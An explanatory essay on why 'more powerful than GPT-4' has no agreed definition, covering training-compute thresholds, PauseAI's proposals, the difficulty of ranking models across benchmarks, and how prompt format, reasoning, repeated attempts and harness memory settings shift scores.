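# Why "better than GPT-4" has no agreed definition: test scores, training compute and legal thresholds for AI capability

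## Where did "more powerful than GPT-4" come from, and what would a definition have to do?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and within weeks people were using it as a yardstick for other models. The best-known example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March in which the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, but it does not explain how to tell whether a system is more powerful than GPT-4.

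The Future of Life Institute addressed this gap in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, which include the objection that "we don't even know what 'more powerful than GPT-4' means". The institute answered that most researchers currently regard the total computation in a training run as "a good proxy for how powerful it is", so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it did not name one. Elsewhere in the FAQs, it called for a pause on "models larger than GPT-4". Power, size and computation are separate properties, but the institute treated them as roughly interchangeable. This was a smaller mistake in 2023 than it would be today, and the word "currently" in the original answer suggests that the institute did not expect computation to remain a good proxy for power indefinitely.

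### Models, scores and compute

The letter was about "systems" and the FAQs about "models". A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that training adjusts until the network predicts text well. A system is what people use, the model together with its standing instructions, tools such as a search engine, filters and interface. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-4 is one of the models OpenAI has run inside it. A developer can improve a system a good deal without changing the model.

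Capability means what a model can do when someone runs it well. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is the result of one run. MMLU, the most important benchmark here, consists of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a score of 86.4% on MMLU for GPT-4, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. To run a benchmark, researchers use a harness, which is software that gives the model the tasks and any tools or memory, then reads its answers. OpenAI published a framework of this kind, OpenAI Evals, alongside GPT-4. A score therefore describes a model under particular conditions. For the 86.4%, OpenAI put five example questions with their answers before each test question.

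Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The figure that recurs in this debate is 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Developers often do not publish their models' training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for the research organisation's database of AI models, explains how its staff estimate the missing values. Epoch AI counts the final training run, excluding the experiments that led up to it.

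People measure compute as a proxy for capability because they cannot measure capability itself. A threshold is a rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and attaches legal duties to the result. The institute's answer in the FAQs gave a proxy but no fixed value to compare it with.

### PauseAI's three conditions

PauseAI is a campaign group that wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general models. In the 9 October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any one of three conditions: it has more than 10^12 parameters, its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or it has "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4".

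A developer can state the parameter count and the planned compute before training starts. The condition on capabilities is circular because it defines "more powerful than GPT-4" as having capabilities beyond those of GPT-4, without specifying which capabilities count, on what tasks, by what margin, or whose expectation decides. PauseAI included it because better data, better training algorithms and better ways of running a model can make a small model perform much better, so limits on size and compute alone would let some dangerous models through. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* makes this argument, but also concedes that a cap on capabilities is "tricky" to enforce, because it is hard to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

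OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes an attempt to predict the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text that was not in its training data, from its training compute. OpenAI trained a series of smaller models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their losses. The curve had the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is training compute, c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and the fit supplies a, b and c. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and it accurately matched the final loss.

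Laws don't define capability in terms of loss, however. OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that some capabilities remain hard to predict, even though it was forecasting its own model and could extrapolate from its own smaller ones. A regulator judging what a planned model was "expected" to do would have much less evidence.

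PauseAI later dropped the circular comparison with GPT-4 from its proposal and used a benchmark score instead. In the version dated 4 February 2025, the third condition is capabilities expected to exceed 86% on MMLU (PauseAI, 2025). The group's page on the risks of a pause kept the older wording. PauseAI (2026) has since revised the proposal again, so the 86% threshold may not be the group's current position.

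A numeric limit is better than a circular definition, but this one is almost certainly GPT-4's own score of 86.4% with the decimal cut off, so GPT-4 itself exceeds it. The compute limit has the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice PauseAI's limit. Epoch AI's list of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP also includes Mistral Large, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25, and Claude 3 Opus, at 1.6 × 10^25. Under the 2024 wording, their compute alone would make both count as "more powerful than GPT-4", even though GPT-4 probably used more. A limit this low doesn't match the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", though a cautious drafter might well want one.

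### Why GPT-4 is an awkward yardstick

Most of the information about GPT-4 that a definition would need is not public. In its technical report, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset construction method, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI estimated the training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the hardware and the length of the training run, and it marks the estimate as low-precision. There is no official parameter count to compare with PauseAI's figure of 10^12.

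A definition would also have to specify which version of GPT-4 it refers to. OpenAI tested the model before and after the stage of training that uses human feedback, and with and without the ability to read images. The human-feedback training made little difference to its scores on multiple-choice exam questions, but the ability to read images sometimes made more. On the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, GPT-4 scored 163 with images and 157 without. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, the version without images did better, with 36 points against 30. On its launch page, *GPT-4*, OpenAI offered customers two versions that could take in different lengths of text. It also announced that the name "gpt-4" would point to newer versions over time unless a customer asked for gpt-4-0314, the version of 14 March. OpenAI later released GPT-4 Turbo and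 GPT-4o, and Epoch AI gives each its own compute estimate.

These updates could change results dramatically. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime. The March version got 84.0% right and the June version 51.1%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version gave in answers averaging 638 characters. The June version's answers averaged fewer than four characters and nearly always said the number was not prime, which was correct about half the time because half the numbers were not. The June version did better than the March version on questions that required combining several facts. The experiment shows only that GPT-4 had stopped demonstrating an ability to test for primes under this prompt, not that it had lost the ability.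 But a rival that scored 70% on the same questions would have been worse than GPT-4 in March and better than it in June.

Outsiders can no longer settle such disputes by testing the original GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down gpt-4-0314 on 26 March 2026, three years after the letter, and scheduled the June 2023 version and GPT-4 Turbo to follow on 23 October 2026. Once shut down, a model "no longer accepts requests through the standard API", which outside software uses to reach it. OpenAI may in some cases provide dedicated capacity for longer, but access to the model would then depend on a company whose own models are being compared with it. The frontier has also moved far past GPT-4. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could already repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times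 a month.

### What a legal definition needs

An open letter or a voluntary pledge can use a loose phrase. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that many existing initiatives on advanced AI rest on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. A law needs a more precise definition, because a company must be able to work out whether the law covers it and a regulator must be able to prove that it does. The problems with the letter's phrase, and with PauseAI's attempts to repair it, suggest five requirements for such a definition.

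1. The developer and the regulator should know the answer before training starts, or early in it. The letter was a call to stop training, and a test that only a finished model can take comes too late for that. It could still govern release.

2. Outsiders should be able to measure it. The institute wanted a "verifiable" pause, and PauseAI's list of ways to verify one includes chip tracking, energy monitoring and inspections of data centres. Those methods can show that a large computation is under way. They reveal very little about what the resulting model can do.

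3. It should be hard to manipulate. In an earlier version of its page on the risks of a pause, PauseAI warned of "strong incentives to stretch the definition" of narrow AI, meaning systems built for one purpose, and for that reason left the word undefined. Any boundary creates the same incentive for a developer who is slightly on the wrong side of it.

4. It should be stable enough to plan by. A company that commits money to a long training run needs to know which rules will apply when the run ends. A product name that its owner can attach to a new model at any time fails this badly. A fixed number does better, though it will age as methods improve.

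5. It should bear some relation to the capability or harm that worries the legislator. Otherwise the law burdens harmless models and misses dangerous ones, however precisely everyone can measure the quantity it uses.

A definition can easily meet some of these requirements at the expense of others. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, has developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer must pause certain work and other developers must pause related work. This ties the trigger closely to harm, but the tests can't be run until the model has been built. The EU and others have since written training compute into law. A developer can state the amount of compute in advance and an inspector can estimate it from outside, but its connection to harm depends on how well compute still predicts what a model can do.

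## Can one model be called better when each wins some of the tests?

PauseAI's 2025 condition, a score above 86% on MMLU, has one advantage over the wording it replaced, in that it uses a single test, on which any two models either tie or one scores higher. With two tests, each model may score higher on one, and "better" then has to be defined.

Model A could be called better than model B if A *dominates* B, meaning that A scores at least as high on every test and higher on at least one. Alternatively, someone could give each test a weight and call the model with the higher weighted average better. If s_i is a model's score on test i and w_i is the weight of that test, with the weights adding up to 1, the weighted average is w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_n s_n.

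If model A dominates model B, meaning it scores at least as high on every test and higher on at least one, A's weighted total is at least as high as B's whatever the weights. If each model wins at least one test, the weights determine which comes first. A's supporters can put A first by placing nearly all the weight on a test it wins, and B's supporters can do the same for B. Rankings based on dominance are therefore hard to dispute, but they leave out many pairs of models. A weighted total can rank those pairs too, but the order then depends on who chose the tests and weights.

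### Two leading models in September 2026

In early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model at the top of the field, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for both on 15 capability benchmarks, not counting safety tests and one composite index. Astra is ahead on 14 of them. Fable 5.1 is ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where it scored 65.0% with tools and Astra 57.2%. Astra therefore does not dominate Fable 5.1, which would require scoring at least as high on every test, even though OpenAI chose the tests in the table.

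Suppose a regulator used only Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which Astra scored 97.6% and Fable 5.1 87.8%. If w is the weight on the exam, the totals are:

- Astra: 57.2w + 97.6(1 − w)
- Fable 5.1: 65.0w + 87.8(1 − w)

Astra wins by 77.4 to 76.4 if the two tests are weighted equally, but Fable 5.1 wins by 74.1 to 73.4 if the exam gets 60% of the weight. Their averages are equal when the exam's weight, w, is about 56%, the solution to 7.8w = 9.8(1 − w). A regulator could defend either the equal weights or the 60% weighting.

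The choice of mathematics test matters as much. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two and Fable 5.1 none. This doesn't look like luck, since Astra solved both problems again every time Epoch AI repeated the attempt. But two problems out of 68 give Astra a lead of only 2.9 percentage points. If this benchmark replaced Tier 4 in the calculation, Fable 5.1 would lead whenever the exam had more than about 27% of the weight, so equal weights would now favour it. A mathematician might well think that solving two open problems counts for more than 7.8 points on an exam, but adding percentages gives a point on each test the same value unless the weights correct for this.

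Companies that publish rankings have to make these choices too. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, had Astra and Fable 5.1 level at 53 on 7 September. Three days earlier, under the previous version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Fable 5.1 in the lead. The company had since replaced two tests, which together carry 15% of the weight, and Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1 on both of the new ones. It had good reasons for the change, including harder tasks and more test questions that developers can't see in advance. But a developer whose legal duties depended on whether its model ranked above or below Fable 5.1 would still have seen its position change over a weekend.

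One model sometimes does dominate another. In OpenAI's table, Astra beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every capability benchmark for which both have a score. But dominance becomes harder to sustain as people add tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, a test of paid work in 44 occupations that uses a chess-style rating. Astra also scored lower on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, by 68% to 72%, although it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own run. Once each model has won a test, adding more tests cannot make either one dominant. If a legal definition required a model to be at least as good as GPT-4 at everything, a developer could easily escape it, because a single result below GPT-4's would be enough.

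### Counting wins instead of adding scores

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual practice of ranking models by average score follows "unspoken utilitarian principles", because a large gain on one task can make up for losses on several others. The paper proposes ranking the models separately on each task, then combining the rankings with a voting rule, as if each were one voter's ranking of candidates. This avoids comparing points on different tests, but it has other problems.

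Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example that involves GPT-4. They used HELM, a testing suite that records the speed and length of a model's answers as well as their accuracy. These were the results on the formal logic questions in MMLU:

| | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Length in bytes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
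| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If each column gets one vote, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to one of the others, so there is no best model. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three criteria and found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. The example is somewhat artificial, since legislators are unlikely to care whether an answer is one or two bytes long. But a cycle can occur with any three criteria that disagree, including three kinds of capability.

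The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this is a general problem. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for benchmarks that use only rankings. They want a method that works for any combination of task rankings and meets three conditions:

- no single task dictates the result;
- if every task ranks A above B, so does the final ranking;
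- the order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on which other models are present.

With at least three tasks and three models, no method can satisfy all of these conditions. In practice, the last one usually fails. Zhang and Hardt illustrate this with nine tasks and three models. From best to worst, the order is 1, 2, 3 on four tasks, 2, 3, 1 on three tasks, and 3, 1, 2 on two tasks. If we compare the models in pairs on every task, models 1 and 2 tie, with each winning 10 of its 18 comparisons. Now add a fourth model that never beats model 2 but beats model 1 on three tasks. Model 2 wins 19 of its 27 comparisons and model 1 wins 16 (Zhang and Hardt print 17, but the rankings they list give 16). Model 2 is now ahead, although the order of the original three models is the same as before on every task.

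Gordienko and colleagues found this in real data too. On the world history questions in MMLU, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models by average rank across accuracy, time and length. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. If a law ranked models this way, a developer could change a rival's legal position by releasing a weaker model.

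Zhang and Hardt also measured how common such instability is. They defined a benchmark's *diversity* as how much its tasks disagree about the order of the models, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for random orders. Its *sensitivity* is how far the final ranking can move after a change that ought not to matter. For benchmarks that average scores, one such change is to mix random answers into a task's answer key, which brings the models' scores closer together without changing their order on that task. For benchmarks that use rankings, the change is to add models from further down the table. Across seven benchmarks of the first type, including MMLU, and eleven of the second, greater diversity was associated with greater sensitivity. No benchmark achieved a better trade-off than the straight line between a benchmark that repeats one task, which is perfectly stable, and a random one. Their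 measure captures the largest possible reshuffle, so ordinary updates may change the ranking less. Even so, a regulator who wants to test general capability needs diverse tasks, and will get a less stable ranking as a result.

Arrow's theorem assumes that the tasks may rank the models in any order, which Gordienko and colleagues think is too pessimistic for benchmarks. Majority voting produces a consistent order if the models can be arranged in a line so that, on each criterion, they rank lower the further they are from a single top position, in either direction. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and criteria from HELM, and in 1,426 of them, about 41%, this pattern held for all 57 subjects. A coherent ranking is therefore often possible, but evaluators have to check the data first, and again whenever new models are added.

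### The case for a single scale

Split results matter less because models that are good at one thing are, to a considerable extent, good at others. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and they summarise the pattern with a general factor, *g*. Researchers have since looked for a similar factor in language models.

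The usual method starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. The researcher rescales every column to the same mean and spread, then finds the weighted total that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This total is the first principal component. If there were five unrelated tests, each component would account for 20% of the variation. The larger the first component's share, the less variation a single number leaves out.

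Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a closely related method, factor analysis, on 12 tests. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository and kept 591 after removing near-copies. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes similar findings by other researchers. Burnell and colleagues applied factor models in 2023, and Ruan and colleagues in 2024 reduced many scores to a few components and used them to predict results on new tasks.

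This is good evidence that "better than GPT-4" has some meaning. Krakauer rescales the first component so that the weakest model in the sample, Llama 2 70B Chat, scores 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, scores 100. On this scale, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 14, GPT-4 scores 58 and GPT-4o scores 86. Almost any sensible weighting will put models as far apart as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in the same order. The choice of weights matters for close pairs such as Astra and Fable 5.1, and companies are most likely to fight over a legal threshold when their models are close to it.

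Calculating the weights statistically still leaves people a choice, because the weights depend on which tests and models they put in the grid. In Krakauer's sample the five tests get almost identical weights, between 0.44 and 0.46, so the general factor is nearly the plain average of the rescaled scores.

### What the general factor may be measuring

A general factor can appear because newer models are better at everything, in which case it partly measures release dates. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain only part of the factor.

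The sample of models matters more. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the period of GPT-4. It explained only 64% among models released from September 2024, which include o1 and DeepSeek R1, reasoning models that work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Krakauer interprets a second component in the later group as "depth of search" against "breadth of recall". Reasoning models were relatively strong on difficult mathematics and science, and older designs on broad knowledge tests such as MMLU. However, the 64% figure is weak evidence of a split, because the later group had only four models and correlations tend to shrink when a sample contains only strong models. If the split is real, a small reasoning model could beat GPT-4 at competition mathematics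 while recalling far fewer facts, so neither model would be better on every test.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides specialisation, because once he subtracts it, the remaining correlations between tests are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting something close to the average of five tests leaves remainders that sum to roughly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. More interestingly, two pairs stay positively correlated: difficult mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming problems.

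The choice of tests can also inflate the factor. Ilić and Gignac caution that similar tests may have inflated it in their study, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own 75% partly as a criticism of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Averaging also hides disagreement between tasks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers 16 systems and 5,896 tasks that involve acting as well as answering, the first component explains 67.1% of the variation between whole benchmarks but only 32.0% between individual tasks. Some of the drop must be noise, since the result on any one task is partly chance. But users and attackers give models individual tasks, which the general factor predicts much less well.

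Scores on different tests could also rise together because developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and aim at the same well-known benchmarks. Kearns, who analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models, argues that the dominant factor largely reflects model size. His statistical model, which accounts for size separately, fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted results on new tests more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues. Ilić and Gignac, however, found that extra parameters brought diminishing returns and concluded that other characteristics must also matter. But if Kearns is even mostly right, a regulator would often learn little more from a general factor than from the parameter count. The factor would also become less reliable as soon as developers found a way to improve small models.

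### Do the tests measure what their names claim?

Tests can rank models consistently and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A reasoning test lacks construct validity if models can pass it by remembering the answers.

Epoch AI is open about the limits of FrontierMath Erdős. A model gets credit only for a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. This prevents disputes over marking, but the model must also translate its proof into Lean, which can be an enormous job. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof in ordinary mathematical prose took 18 pages, and a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. Fable 5.1's score of zero means that it didn't both find a proof and write it in Lean within $300, but it may still have had useful mathematical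 ideas. Epoch AI also warns that Erdős problems are not representative of mathematics as a whole.

Many benchmarks come with much less explanation. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, selected from 46,114 articles at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They examined how each one defined its subject, chose its tasks and supported its claims. About 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions covered concepts that researchers disagree about or have not clearly defined. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% relied partly on questions chosen because they were easy to obtain.

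Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of convenient questions with AIME, an American school mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle large numbers. A law that used such a score to measure "mathematical ability" would have the same flaw, even though nobody had chosen to include it.

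The review's percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 articles reached only moderate agreement (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). A test may also be good even if the article describing it offers no evidence of validity. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models. Without these, a regulator can't tell whether a one-point lead over GPT-4 would appear again in a second run of the same test.

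## How far can the score of an unchanged model move with the way it is tested?

Running the same test twice on the same model usually changes the score a little, because a language model picks its words partly at random. The tester's choices can change it much more. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, used to run a public ranking of them. An MMLU question in its *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* can serve as an example. It asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation, and offers four answers marked A to D. The correct answer is A, which says the crisis damaged support for the American model of political economy and capitalism.

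To score a model, the tester has to decide how to word the questions, whether to show worked examples, how much reasoning to allow and how many attempts to give. The tester also chooses what memory and tools the model has, how to read its answers and how to average the results.

### Wording and worked examples

In 2023, three common programs for running MMLU presented this question slightly differently. One put "Question:" before the question and "Choices:" before the answers, another used only "Question:", and the original MMLU program used neither label. Small differences like these can change a model's answer.

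In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the capital letters, spacing, punctuation and numbering in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten randomly chosen formats per task, the median gap between the scores for the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56.

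Formatting also changed which model came first. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points in a different format. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so testing every model in the same format doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

Those models are now old, but *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models, using six multiple-choice benchmarks that included MMLU. It added typing errors, odd spacing, stray punctuation and irrelevant context, or paraphrased the question, without changing the correct answer. The most damaging change to individual words, such as a typing error, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by an average of 9.3. The most damaging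 paraphrase lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

These figures probably overstate the problem for an official test. A careful tester wouldn't fill the questions with typing errors. Romanou and colleagues also report the worst result in each group of changes. They ran each version only once, so some of the drop is chance, and they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The ranking of six models also counts as changed if only two neighbouring models swap places.

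*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found much more stable results on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. It compared prompts that gave no special instructions, told the model to act as an expert, or set a fixed answer format. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores so close to 100% have little room to move, but the smaller models showed no significant differences either. Current models seem to be sensitive to some changes and not others, so a regulator would have to try several wordings to find out which ones affect the score on a particular test.

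The tester can also show the model some solved questions first, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's MMLU score. This generally helps because the model is more likely to reply with one of the four answer letters, but it can also lower the score. On one yes-or-no legal task in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time after seeing examples, although only about half the correct answers were "yes". Without the examples, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time and got 92.9% of the questions right, so it could do the task even though the first run suggested otherwise.

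### Reasoning and repeated attempts

A model may answer the question about the financial crisis immediately or work through it first. In 2023, this choice decided a well-publicised comparison between Google's Gemini Ultra and GPT-4. Google reported that Gemini Ultra had won on MMLU by 90.0% to 87.3%, but its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), also has results from other methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
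|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most likely answer, without reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of reasoning | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 chains of reasoning, with a fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

In the last row, the model wrote 32 separate chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agreed on an answer, the harness used that answer. Otherwise, it used the model's most likely answer without reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions. This fallback added five points to Gemini Ultra's score and nothing to GPT-4's.

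GPT-4 was ahead under the other three methods. Google tested both models the same way in the comparison Gemini Ultra won, and it also published the results in which Gemini Ultra trailed. Still, the table makes PauseAI's threshold of 86% on MMLU hard to apply, because Gemini Ultra exceeds it only with the fallback and GPT-4 falls below it when answering without reasoning.

Google's method combines 32 attempts into one answer. Other testers count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 30%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%, with four attempts and about 97% with ten.

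This calculation can be badly wrong when applied to an average score. A model might score 30% because it always solves the same three questions in ten and never solves the others, in which case it would still score 30% after four attempts. Even on a single question, attempts are not independent if the model gets feedback on why its earlier attempts failed, or if its settings make it give the same answer every time.

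When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 99.2% on a test of reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works without its source code). The programmer Simon Willison notes that this score was for success "within four attempts". If the attempts on each problem were independent, Astra's average score on a single attempt could have been anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%, so the reported score can't be compared with a rival's single-attempt score. Allowing four attempts may be realistic for a programmer who can test each solution, but not for someone who asks a medical question once and can't check the answer.

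### Memory, tools and computing limits

Some benchmarks require a long series of actions rather than the single reply that a multiple-choice question needs, and scores on them depend heavily on how much the harness lets the model remember. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, in results published on the same day.

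The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model can keep only the notes it writes during the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between moves and, when the conversation becomes too long, replaces the earlier part with a shorter version (compaction).

These features made far more difference than the amount of reasoning Astra did. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting to 62.7% at "max". With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning set to "none". Both headline figures are the best of six settings, and ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once. Small differences between settings may therefore be due to chance, but the 37-point gap between the headline figures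 is too large to explain that way.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the "apples-to-apples comparison across providers" and now reports both results with labels, but the labels are easily dropped when others repeat the scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, spread widely, including in The Next Web's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%, which is still much higher.

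OpenAI had objected to the official harness before Astra's launch. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and used compaction. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its customers get in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. The company benefits from higher scores, but its argument is reasonable, because an identical interface can put a model at a disadvantage if it was trained to rely on its earlier reasoning.

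ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of custom software, though, because people can build their own solution to a game into the harness, and the score then partly measures their work. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness but 0% on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's memory features are different because they contain no strategy for any particular game. The Standard result is therefore better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter result is better evidence of what Astra can do when someone runs it well. Lawmakers would have to specify which result a law refers to.

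Tools raise the same issue. ARC Prize turns off web search and code execution unless it states otherwise. In a separate experiment, it let Astra run code, and the model wrote a maze solver and other programs for the games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and the people in its human tests had no such help.

The computer on which a model works can also affect its score. If the memory limit is strict, a brief spike in memory use can shut down the model's workspace and make it fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Anthropic tested six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) reports that the scores differed by up to 6 points, and that Anthropic advised scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers had documented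 and matched their settings.

### Reading the answer

When the model has replied to the question about the financial crisis, the harness has to decide whether the reply is correct. The three MMLU programs that Hugging Face compared did this in different ways:

- The original program looked at the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. It gave a point for the correct letter even if the model was more likely to write something else entirely.
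- HELM, the Stanford testing suite, required the model to produce the correct letter itself.
- EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including their text as well as their letters.

Hugging Face ran all three on the same models. The results for three of them were:

| | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
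| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

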